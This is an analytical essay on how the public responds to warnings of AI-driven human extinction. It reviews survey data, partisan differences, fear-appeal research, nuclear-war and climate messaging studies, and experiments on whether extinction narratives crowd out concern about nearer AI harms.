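The gap between belief and priority is clearest in a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted from May 29 to June 3, 2026 (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In the survey, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% put AI among their top two issues. Since 25% thought extinction was likely but left AI out of their top two, only 2% did both. So about 7% of those who expected extinction put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of everyone else. The figures are rounded, so the true gap could be wider or narrower, but expecting extinction seems to have made little difference to whether voters prioritized AI.

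The words "don't care" in the title are too strong. A voter who ranks AI third, behind rent and a parent's medical bills, cares about it a good deal.

AI stayed low in rankings of public concerns after the September warnings. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) covers a poll from October 2–5. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) lists the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran as voters' top priorities at the end of October. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) describes another survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI. These rankings measure relative concern, so AI can worry people more than it did a year ago without moving up if prices also worry them more.

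Some of the evidence for AI's low rank is weaker than it looks. SmarterArticles points out that AI was missing from the 16 national worries Gallup measured in March 2026, but people could choose only from the issues Gallup offered, so the list doesn't show where they would have placed AI. Gallup avoids this problem by also regularly asking Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. *Government Still Leads as Nation's Top Problem* reports that in February 29% named government and poor leadership and 20% named immigration. However, this question picks up only what is uppermost in a person's mind, so it can miss their other worries.

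AI ranks much higher when a survey lets people report many fears at once. Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) describes Chapman University's annual survey of American fears, which had AI fears in its top ten for the first time. AI "harming the political process" came third and AI hurting the economy seventh, both ahead of climate change. Chapman collected the answers in the spring, months before Coxon's resignation. The results show that people don't avoid AI as a subject, but because these fears are mostly about institutions, they don't show whether people avoid the subject of extinction.

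### What people did

Far fewer people have taken action on existential risk than polls suggest are worried about it. On February 28, 2026, PauseAI and another group, Pull the Plug, marched past AI companies' offices in London in what PauseAI called the largest protest yet about AI safety. SmarterArticles puts the turnout at around 300. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) included a photograph of a small group with signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety.

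SmarterArticles treats the London march as an exact measure of the gap between belief and behaviour. But the march took place six months before the September warnings, so it can't show how anyone responded to them. Most people who hold an opinion never march for it, so a fair comparison would need the turnout for another danger that the same share of people believed in and had known about for as long.

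Voting is harder to interpret than marching. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 71% of registered voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails. But voters have to choose a candidate's whole platform. A voter who wants strict AI rules and lower prices may prefer one party's candidate on AI and another's on prices, and the result won't show which issue decided the vote. Unless someone asks voters why they chose as they did, the November 3 midterm results won't show how many were thinking about AI. Counts of letters and calls to legislators would be more informative if they separated concerns about extinction from concerns about jobs and data centers.

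Voters may also have had trouble finding a party to support on AI. In the same poll, 16% gave no opinion on which party would handle AI better, compared with 4% to 6% on healthcare, the economy and four other issues. Ortutay and Sanders report that about four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI. They quote Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota whose main worry was self-driving trucks. He brought up *The Terminator* without apparent difficulty and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

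None of this evidence records people choosing not to read about AI risk. To measure that, a news site could take an article about extinction from AI and an equally long one about AI and jobs by the same reporter, then compare how many readers open each and how soon they leave. It would also have to account for readers who avoid all bad news, and ask some of those who left whether they were frightened or bored.

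### The party split

Concern about extinction hardly depended on politics in 2023, but it did by 2026. The first two rows of the table come from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*; the third from WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's report of another YouGov survey; the fourth from the Public First poll; and the last from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

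| View | Left-leaning group | Right-leaning group |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, 2023 | 42% of liberals | 45% of conservatives |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, 2026 | 61% of liberals | 44% of conservatives |
| AI could someday threaten humanity's existence, August 2023 | 75% of Democrats | 78% of Republicans |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, September 2026 | 70% of Harris voters | 60% of Trump voters |
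| AI's risks are very serious, September 2026 | 53% of Democrats | 29% of Republicans |

Concern rose 19 points among liberals but did not change among conservatives. Both groups are equally mortal, so if fear of death alone decided how people respond to warnings, concern should have changed similarly in both. Something about political identity must be part of the explanation.

Republicans may be taking their cue from a leader they trust, since Trump has called the danger a hoax, but the timing fits only partly. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, Republicans were the more confident party, and Trump didn't make his remarks until September. His earlier support for the industry may have had the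 same effect, or Democrats may have come to associate AI with technology executives and a government they disliked.

Solution aversion could also contribute, since the proposed remedies involve regulating companies. Some of the change may not come from people changing their minds, because the people who called themselves liberal in 2026 were not all the same people as in 2023. Some respondents also probably answer polls to show support for their political side rather than to report what they believe.

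Democrats and Republicans differ more about how serious and urgent the danger is than about whether it exists. As late as October 2025, Travis M., writing for the research group Clearer Thinking, found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI. The gap on extinction in the Public First poll was only ten points, and most Democrats and Republicans in the Associated Press poll agreed that the government should keep AI under human control.

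### Fear, distance or something else

The polls are strong evidence against the most extreme version of the avoidance view, in which much of the public can't engage with extinction at all. People readily answer questions about extinction and name other deadly dangers. Another world war came second in the Chapman survey. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where Americans could pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, 55% chose nuclear war.

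In the late 2024 survey that MarketingProfs describes, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about the end of the human race, compared with 36% of everyone. This also counts against the avoidance view, which predicts that the most worried people will know the least, though people's ratings of their own knowledge are unreliable and they may have become worried only after learning about AI. People could still admit the danger to a pollster and then push it away, but someone who feels nothing could give the same answers.

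Several findings fit better with the idea that people see AI's risks as distant from themselves. Clearer Thinking found that 55% of participants were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, while only 2.4% were more worried about themselves than about society. Polls about jobs show a similar gap. Gallup (2026) reports that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next decade, but *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that only 27% of workers worried that technology would make their own job obsolete. The two questions aren't identical, and many of the workers who weren't worried may be right that their jobs are safe. Still, people seem to expect the harm to fall mostly on others.

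Jain also favours distance as an explanation, arguing that the danger stays theoretical until voters see its effects in their own lives. His survey found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering or manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. Two industries are weak evidence for a general rule, and voters may have more sympathy for factory workers.

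Data centers are the part of AI that has provoked organised local opposition, which seems to be stronger evidence that people engage more with risks close to home. In the poll that EconoTimes cites, 72% opposed having one in their community. But residents can also hope to stop a data center by turning up at a council meeting. Under the economists' account of information avoidance, people engage more whenever they can do something useful, so the success of these campaigns doesn't show whether people turn away from other AI risks because those risks are distant or because they feel helpless.

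Neither view fits the party split well, or the steady lead of prices and healthcare over AI, which can be explained without any special psychology. A voter can think extinction is possible, doubt that either party would prevent it, and vote on the cost of groceries. Theusch's remark that he can't control what happens sounds like that kind of judgement. He may also have been frightened and wanted to end an uncomfortable conversation, and a poll can't distinguish between the two explanations.

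## Does fear stop people from acting or move them to act?

Ron Theusch, the truck driver, said he couldn't do anything to control AI. According to one influential theory, frightened people act when they can see something useful to do and otherwise avoid the subject. Most of the evidence comes from health campaigns, where the useful step is usually obvious.

### Two ways of dealing with a threat

Researchers call a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat a fear appeal. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte set out to explain why some fear appeals work and others fail. Her paper, *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, introduced the extended parallel process model, which Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, later applied to technological hazards. In the model, a listener goes through these steps:

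1. The listener judges the threat, meaning how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to happen to them. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they do nothing.
2. If the threat seems serious, they become afraid and judge efficacy. They ask whether the recommended step would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy). If the message doesn't tell them, they rely on what they already believe.
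3. If they think they can avert the threat, they deal with the danger by changing their attitudes, plans or behaviour. Witte calls this danger control.
4. If the threat seems greater than their power to avert it, they deal with their fear instead. They avoid the subject, call the warning overblown or resent whoever gave it. Witte calls this fear control.

The table applies the model to four invented messages about AI.

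| Threat and efficacy | Message | Predicted reaction |
|---|---|---|
| High threat, high efficacy | "AI could escape human control within ten years. Your senator has the deciding vote on safety tests, and voters' calls have changed her mind before." | The reader calls the senator |
| High threat, low efficacy | "AI will probably kill us all, and nobody can stop the companies building it." | The reader puts the leaflet down or decides the writer is a crank |
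| Low threat, high efficacy | "AI might cause trouble in a century or two. Our petition takes a minute to sign, and petitions like it work." | The reader shrugs |
| Low threat, low efficacy | "AI may pose some long-term risks, though it is unclear what anyone could do." | The reader shrugs |

The model allows for both the distance view, in which people feel no threat and stop at the first step, and the look-away view, in which people feel helpless and reach the last. But someone who reads the arguments and finds them weak also stops at the first step, so indifference alone doesn't show whether the danger felt remote or the reader disagreed.

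Witte suggested that hazards people both dread and see as unknown, such as nuclear reactor accidents, tend to combine high threat with low efficacy. An AI catastrophe would probably be one of these hazards. She contrasted them with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses. Tests were cheap and simple, but most Americans ignored official advice to use them because they thought the threat was slight.

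Witte recommends telling people who are already frightened more about what they can do. She cites a poll taken near two French nuclear power stations after Chernobyl, in which 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened.

The model is harder to apply to political action. Witte lists angry protests by a reactor's neighbours as a form of fear control, but protesting is one of the few ways an ordinary person can try to reduce the danger from AI, so the same march could count as either fear control or danger control.

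She also proposed a score for telling the reactions apart, calculated by subtracting a person's standardized threat rating from their standardized efficacy rating. A negative score predicts fear control. She tried it in two pilot studies, in which 40 and 146 students read messages about preventing AIDS, and called the results preliminary. In the smaller study, students with positive scores had more favourable attitudes to condoms, but their intentions to use them did not differ significantly from those of the other students. Standardizing compares each student with the group's average, so roughly half of any group will score below zero, however frightened the group is. Campaigners therefore can't use the score to estimate what share of the public is in fear control.

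Asking people directly doesn't solve the problem. As Witte says of people who defensively avoid a threat, "if they are, they won't know it".

### What experiments on fear appeals found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles containing 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who saw a more frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On average, the more frightening message moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the recommended direction (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35).

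Messages that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those that didn't. This supports a weak version of Witte's idea, that telling people what they can do makes a warning work better, but contradicts the strong version, that a warning backfires without such a statement. The team found no type of message, audience or recommended behaviour for which fear appeals backfired on average.

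Results varied widely between studies. In a 2009 study by Wong and Cappella, a fear appeal had no effect on intentions without an efficacy message (−0.01) and a large effect with one (0.81). In a much smaller 1987 study by Wurtele and Maddux, the effect was 1.42 without an efficacy message and −0.11 with one about self-efficacy. The overall difference between 0.43 and 0.21 comes from comparing studies that may have differed in other ways, so Tannenbaum's team treats it as a correlation.

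The results count against Trippenbach and colleagues' claim that most people will dismiss a message that reminds them of death. The messages in 89 of the 248 samples used the word "death" and still worked on average, with an effect of 0.16 when researchers measured it the same day and 0.35 when they measured it more than two weeks later. The least successful group of messages mentioned death while asking people to give up something that boosted their self-esteem, such as tanning. Its average effect was −0.11, but the confidence interval ran from −0.41 to 0.18, so the true effect could be zero or slightly positive.

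Very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05), though only 21 samples allowed a proper comparison. If this holds for AI, a writer who has already explained that people could lose control of it has little to gain from describing in detail the deaths that could follow.

Specialists still disagree about whether fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics who think these appeals provoke defensive reactions and work only in rare cases. Few studies measure what people go on to do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study in the review measured behaviour, and it found that adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people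 got vaccinated.

### A danger that nobody can remove alone

More than 80% of the samples in the meta-analysis concerned health. A tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it even if nobody else acts, but writing to a legislator about AI makes someone safer only if many other people also act and governments and companies respond.

People may doubt that they can take an action (self-efficacy) or that it would work (response efficacy). Giving up smoking raises the first doubt, because it is hard even though it works. Signing a petition about AI is easy but may achieve nothing, which raises the second. Campaigners who stress that their petition takes only a minute are therefore reassuring people about self-efficacy, when the doubt is about response efficacy.

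Political campaigns also usually need people to act more than once. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 for one-time acts, such as getting vaccinated, and 0.21 for repeated acts, such as exercising. Only 13 samples dealt with the environment or society. Their average effect was 0.24, but the confidence interval ran from 0.02 to 0.45, so we can learn little from them about how well fear works for shared dangers.

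Health campaigners also rarely have to persuade people that the disease exists. Someone who gets a frightening message about AI but doubts the risk may need better evidence before advice about what to do is relevant.

### Viewers of *The Day After*

Nuclear war is a closer comparison, because no individual can prevent it and it could kill almost everyone. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed more than 50 studies. In one local survey, people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at about one in three, and in another at about one in two. Around 70% of Americans rated their chances of surviving one as poor. Yet most people seldom worried about it, and most did nothing beyond telling pollsters they favoured a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons.

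Fiske compares the average American living with the threat of nuclear war to a friend who had a one-in-three chance of dying of cancer and carried on with her normal life. Some people called her brave and others said she was denying reality. Fiske also points out that most people do little about any political issue, so their inaction on nuclear war needs no special explanation.

About 100 million people watched *The Day After* when the American network ABC showed it on November 20, 1983 (Overpeck, 2012, *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*). Dozens of research teams studied its effects. The research that Fiske reviewed found that people thought about nuclear war more for several weeks, whether or not they had watched, which suggests that the publicity mattered as much as the film. Some felt more worried or hopeless, but studies repeatedly found no change in people's views on arms control or defence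 spending. These findings support a more modest claim than that of Trippenbach and colleagues, who credit the film with changing public opinion and policy.

The film didn't produce a flood of letters or calls to the White House or Congress. But some people did call a free number that an antinuclear group had advertised on television, mostly to ask for information. So a frightening film led at least some viewers to engage with the danger rather than avoid it.

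Steyaert (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, predicted that a film about nuclear war would make viewers less inclined to try to stop such a war, because it frightened them without offering a clear way to remove the threat. Instead, the 63 students in the study generally felt more negative about nuclear weapons after watching it.

Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. In the second survey, people felt less able to help prevent a war, had less desire to survive one and reacted to the idea more passively. Yet more of them planned to act, especially among those who had watched, which is the opposite of what Witte's model would suggest. Many of the changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched, so the survey can't isolate the film's effect. It also recorded only intentions,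 which are much easier to form than to carry out.

According to Fiske, antinuclear activists differed from other people mainly in thinking about nuclear war often, typically for several minutes a day, and in believing that citizens working together could help prevent it. Some studies also found that activists were more worried but less hopeless than other people. This fits Witte's model, but the activists may have gained their confidence from campaigning.

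Survivalists, by contrast, thought that a nuclear war could not be prevented but that they could survive it. They built shelters and stored food, and they reported little worry. The AI researchers who, according to Jacob Coxon, looked at rural property may have been thinking something similar. Fear can lead people to prepare privately in this way without taking any political action.

President Reagan saw the film before the public did. In a diary entry quoted by Mental Floss, he wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed" and concluded that the country must do everything it could to have a deterrent and prevent a nuclear war. An antinuclear campaigner could have felt just as depressed and concluded that the weapons had to be eliminated. Fear of AI may likewise lead one person to want a pause and another to want their own country to build the most powerful systems first.

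### Gloomy messages about the climate

The nuclear studies mostly compared the same people before and after, or viewers with nonviewers. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) instead randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 ways of encouraging action on climate change, or to a control group that read a passage from a novel. One of the 11 was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change.

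Participants then said whether they would share on social media that cutting out meat and dairy at two of every three meals could lower food-related carbon emissions by 60%. Later they could do up to eight pages of a dull task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page they finished, the researchers paid for a real tree.

The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other approach. But people who read it planted fewer trees than the control group. The message also reduced support for climate policies among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate.

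Vlasceanu's team suggests that a vivid account of the danger may have made planting a few trees seem futile, as Witte's model would predict. Another possible explanation is that participants ran out of patience, because the approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest. After the team adjusted for time, five of the 11 approaches increased planting, but the gloomy message wasn't one of them. Still, gloom can't be the whole explanation, because two less gloomy approaches (an appeal to work together and writing a letter to a future generation) had also reduced planting before the adjustment.

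The effect may also depend on the task. Making climate change feel closer reduced tree planting in the main experiment. But participants in six of the countries also did a different task, and *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* reports that the same approach made them more willing to exert effort.

The safest lesson for AI campaigners is that how often a post is shared is a poor measure of its success. A frightening post about extinction could spread widely without making readers any more willing to volunteer an evening.

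### Anxiety about AI, withdrawal and support for regulation

Most studies of "AI anxiety" measure something other than fear of advanced AI's risks, which limits what they can show about how that fear affects behaviour. *Psychological Contracts and Emotional Labor in the Age of AI* lists the usual components: anxiety about learning to use AI, anxiety about losing one's job to it, unease about how opaque it is, and "sociotechnical blindness". The last includes the belief that AI may operate without human oversight, which the definition treats as a misconception. A person worried about loss of control could therefore get a high anxiety score for a belief that many AI researchers share.

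Research on withdrawal has the same limitation. *Assessing the Effect of Artificial Intelligence Anxiety on Turnover Intention* studies employees of small and medium-sized Turkish firms, and treats quiet quitting, or doing no more than a job requires, as a link between AI anxiety and wanting to leave. An employee who expects a machine to take their job may have good reason to put in less effort or look for other work, but this doesn't show that people who fear extinction withdraw from politics.

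Surveys about regulation come closer to the question, and they point towards engagement:

- *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans. Those who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development or banning some advanced forms of it.
- *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that Europeans who feared AI might become uncontrollable were also more concerned that regulation was insufficient.

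The surveys suggest that the most worried people have stronger opinions about what governments should do, which is the opposite of what one would expect if fear generally made people refuse to think about AI. However, both surveys are correlational, because the researchers measured people's views of the risk and didn't change them. Someone who distrusts technology companies might see more risk in AI and also want stricter rules, without either view causing the other. Seeing AI as risky also isn't the same as being afraid of it, and telling a pollster that one supports regulation takes even less effort than sharing a post.

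### Believing that nothing can stop it

A person who thinks advanced AI is inevitable has no reason to try to prevent it, however frightening it seems. In Witte's terms, their response efficacy is zero. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examined how this belief affected a series of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses often described AI as unstoppable. William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Senator Richard Blumenthal knew that various experts had called for pausing AI or curbing its spread, but he argued that neither was feasible.

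The analysis suggests that believing AI progress is inevitable makes legislators' work easier, because they can stop worrying about problems they think nobody can solve. But the causation could also run the other way, since a politician who doesn't want to confront a powerful industry has a reason to call its progress unstoppable. The analysis is a close reading of what people said in a few hearings, so it can't show what the senators would have done if they had thought a pause was possible.

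Believing that AI is inevitable also doesn't have to lead to despair. An enthusiast may be delighted that nobody can stop AI, and a safety campaigner may accept that someone will build it and work on making it safer. Fiske describes "altruistic fatalists" who thought nuclear war was quite possible and couldn't be prevented, yet reported little anxiety and thought people should work for the good of humanity in the meantime. Researchers surveying people about AI would need to ask separately whether they think anyone can stop it, whether they think anyone can make it safer, and how they feel about each.

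### Distress among people who worry about AI

PauseAI's comparison with an untreatable cancer describes how some people feel when they take the danger seriously. Clinicians have begun to describe similar distress. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, lists fear for human survival as one of five categories of anxiety about AI. The review links this fear to threats that people find hard to predict, influence or control, and says imagined scenarios, news coverage and experts' warnings can strengthen the fear. It also mentions negative cognitive biases and difficulty tolerating uncertainty.

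In *Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students*, an interview study, one student said "We are doomed" and another wondered whether this was the end for humanity. One participant said they couldn't share these feelings with others, which resembles the silence Norgaard found in Norway.

The students mostly said they despaired because AI was making people less skilled, less useful and no longer the smartest beings on the planet. They didn't describe a machine takeover. Other reports have a similar emphasis. Futurism's *People Being Replaced by AI Are Suffering a Deep Sense of Worthlessness* reports that past clients and readers have repeatedly asked the psychologist Elaine Ryan, "Where do I fit now?" *The impact of AI on people at work*, from BACP, a British professional body for counsellors, is mainly about jobs. An editorial, *Mental health in the age of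 artificial intelligence*, describes a survey in Saudi Arabia that found significant anxiety about AI, including fears that humans would become obsolete.

These accounts show that some people are suffering, but not how common this is, because people who talk to therapists or volunteer for interviews aren't typical. They also don't follow people over time, so they can't show whether distress leads to campaigning, avoidance or neither. Research on nuclear war had the same problem. Fiske reports that nuclear anxiety was correlated with drug use, low self-esteem and a lack of social support, but researchers couldn't tell whether fear of war had made people vulnerable or vulnerable people had become preoccupied with war.

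### Pairing a warning with something to do

The best evidence for giving people something to do comes from health messages, where warnings with efficacy statements had about twice the average effect of warnings without them. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), a climate study, suggests that hope may also matter for shared dangers. It randomly assigned some people to receive messages about two futures, one where society fails to act on climate change and one where collective action succeeds. In an exploratory analysis of 1,654 people, those who thought the bad future was likely were more supportive of climate policy, and so were those who thought the good future was likely.

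The messages made people feel worse about the bad future and better about the good one, but they also made the good one seem less likely. A campaigner could easily make the same mistake with AI by describing a disaster so convincingly that any solution seems hopeless. But the link between hope and policy support is only a correlation, because the researchers assigned the messages at random but couldn't assign what people believed.

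None of the AI studies described here randomly varied both the warning and the advice about what to do. A researcher could randomly assign people to receive a warning about AI, a concrete way to help, both or neither, and count how many took a real step, such as sending a letter to a legislator. The experiment would have to be large because few people take such steps. If 4% of people sent a letter after the warning alone and 6% did after the warning with advice, reliably detecting the difference would take about 1,900 people in each of those two groups.

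The advice would also have to be believable. Readers who think a letter will make no difference are just as helpless with a legislator's address as without one, and an exaggerated promise could make the warning less credible. The researcher should ask people how likely they think the step is to work, and check whether those who received the advice became more hopeful.

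## Do nearer worries move people more, and do they compete with extinction?

Some campaigners who fear human extinction talk in public about jobs and children instead, because they expect more people to respond. To judge that choice, we need to know which worry moves people more and whether worrying about one danger makes people worry less about another. A leaflet about jobs might get more signatures than one about extinction, but make its readers think less about extinction than they did before.

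### The 2025 message test

On October 20–21, 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, each respondent saw four random messages and chose the most and least compelling.

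Of the six themes tested, messages about jobs and children did best. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Respondents more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least compelling. Existential risk had the lowest score overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups. It did a little better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth.

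Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Because people have to choose, they can't give nearly everything a high score, as they often do with ratings. If each person sees each message once, the simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of people who chose it as least compelling from the number who chose it as most compelling, then divide by the number who saw it.

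| Message (invented example) | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 6 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Children | 3 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Weapons | 0 | 2 | −0.2 |
| Extinction | 1 | 7 | −0.6 |

MaxDiff measures relative preference, so it can't show how many people a message would bring to a protest. Because the scores add up to zero, at least one message has to score below zero unless they all tie. The table could look exactly the same if all four messages would persuade every reader to call their representative, with extinction only slightly less compelling than the rest, or if none would persuade anyone to act.

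Averages also hide disagreement. A message that half of people pick as most compelling and half pick as least compelling scores zero, the same as a message that nobody picks as either. The first message may be much more useful to a protest movement, which needs some very committed people more than mild approval from everybody.

The respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people often do badly. The team's focus groups give a specific reason to doubt the winning theme: participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Each theme had only three messages, so one poor message could lower a whole theme's score. Mental health scored badly mainly because of a line about an AI therapist that "made me doubt what's even real anymore". Without it, the theme averaged about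 zero.

Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, and the result supports the campaign strategy their paper recommends, which is a reason to want an independent replication. However, people who fear extinction themselves had no obvious reason to want that worry to come last.

The test didn't measure fear, so we can't tell from it why extinction did badly. People might have picked it as least compelling because it frightened them, because it felt remote or because they didn't believe it. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, but that theme did better than existential risk, so a reminder of death can't be the whole explanation. Inequality also did poorly, though it is much less frightening than either.

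Nearness doesn't fully explain what worries people either. *Study Report*, Travis M.'s longer account of the Clearer Thinking survey, ranks 16 concerns about AI by how much they worried 403 Americans in October 2025. Misinformation came first, jobs fourth and superintelligence thirteenth, which roughly fits the message test. But autonomous weapons came sixth, while low-quality AI content and relationships with chatbots, which people can already see, came below superintelligence. Many neighbouring ranks were too close to separate statistically, but people still seem to consider how bad a harm would be as well as how near it is.

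### Is there a limit to how much people can worry?

The psychologist Elke Weber, who co-wrote *Risk as Feelings*, proposed in the 1990s that people have a "finite pool of worry", so a new worry has to displace an old one. She was trying to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls, and researchers later applied the idea to climate change. If it also holds for AI, a campaign about jobs could make people worry less about extinction, or vice versa.

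Some evidence supports the idea that worries compete. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, review studies in which concern about climate change fell during the recession that began in 2008. They also describe an experiment in which Europeans supported climate policies less when a message mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression than when it was about the climate alone.

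The pandemic was a harder test because it gave almost everyone a serious new worry at once. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*. People rated climate change as serious as before on three of four measures. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average rating fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Even during lockdown, 55% considered climate change the bigger future threat to the world, while 33% chose COVID-19.

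People took the climate about as seriously as before the pandemic but gave it a smaller share of their attention. The share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% in the six months after it began. Tweets about COVID-19 made up only 1.5% of the total, so adding them to the usual conversation would have lowered the climate share to about 0.143%.

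In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found that as COVID-19 took up more worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China, people paid less attention to climate change but didn't worry about it any less. They concluded that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that there is limited evidence for a finite pool of worry.

Worry can even spread from one danger to another, which psychologists call affect generalization. Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from autumn 2023. Among those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56% were highly worried about extreme weather linked to climate change, compared with 44% of those the war had affected least. The survey can't show that the war caused the difference, because nobody asked the same people before the invasion, and some may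 worry more about everything.

In the Clearer Thinking survey, people who worried more about any one of 16 AI concerns also tended to worry more about the others, with an average correlation of 0.48. For example, someone who worried about lost jobs was more likely to worry about superintelligence. We would see the opposite if everyone had the same fixed amount of worry to divide up. But each person's worry could still be limited, because the same pattern could appear if some people have much more worry to divide than others. To find out whether worries compete, a researcher has to raise one and see what happens to the others.

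The effect may also depend on which worry comes first. Sotis (2023), in *Interactions between concerns for the environment and other sources of concern*, used surveys from 31 European countries between 2012 and 2019 and a model that biologists developed for predators and prey. In its simplest form, with *E* for concern about the environment and *M* for concern about the economy, the model is

d*E*/d*t* = *E*(*r* + *aE* + *bM*),

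with a matching equation for *M*. The left side is how fast environmental concern is growing. If *b* is negative, economic worry reduces environmental worry, much as foxes reduce the number of rabbits. If *b* is positive, economic worry makes environmental worry grow.

Sotis found that economic worry often reduced environmental worry, while environmental worry often increased economic worry. If AI followed this pattern, talking about jobs could reduce concern about extinction, but talking about extinction would not reduce concern about jobs. This is only an analogy, and the findings describe national trends, but they are a good reason to test each direction separately.

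### What happens when people read about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether narratives about extinction reduce concern about nearer harms, using three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They ran the first with 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third with 4,800 Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, and nobody took part more than once.

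The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, about either existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. The last column gives the P value corrected for the number of tests. This correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if none were true.

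| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability, immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
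| Likelihood, immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but only by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently make immediate harms seem less serious. Most of the estimates were in the opposite direction, as they would be if worry spread from one danger to another, but only one was clearly different from zero.

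The exception is in the second experiment, where the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42, but this narrowly missed significance after the correction. The larger third experiment found a small rise instead. Its P value before correction (0.45) implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so a fall of 0.42 is hard to reconcile with its result, but a small fall remains possible. The third experiment had no British participants, so it wasn't an exact repeat.

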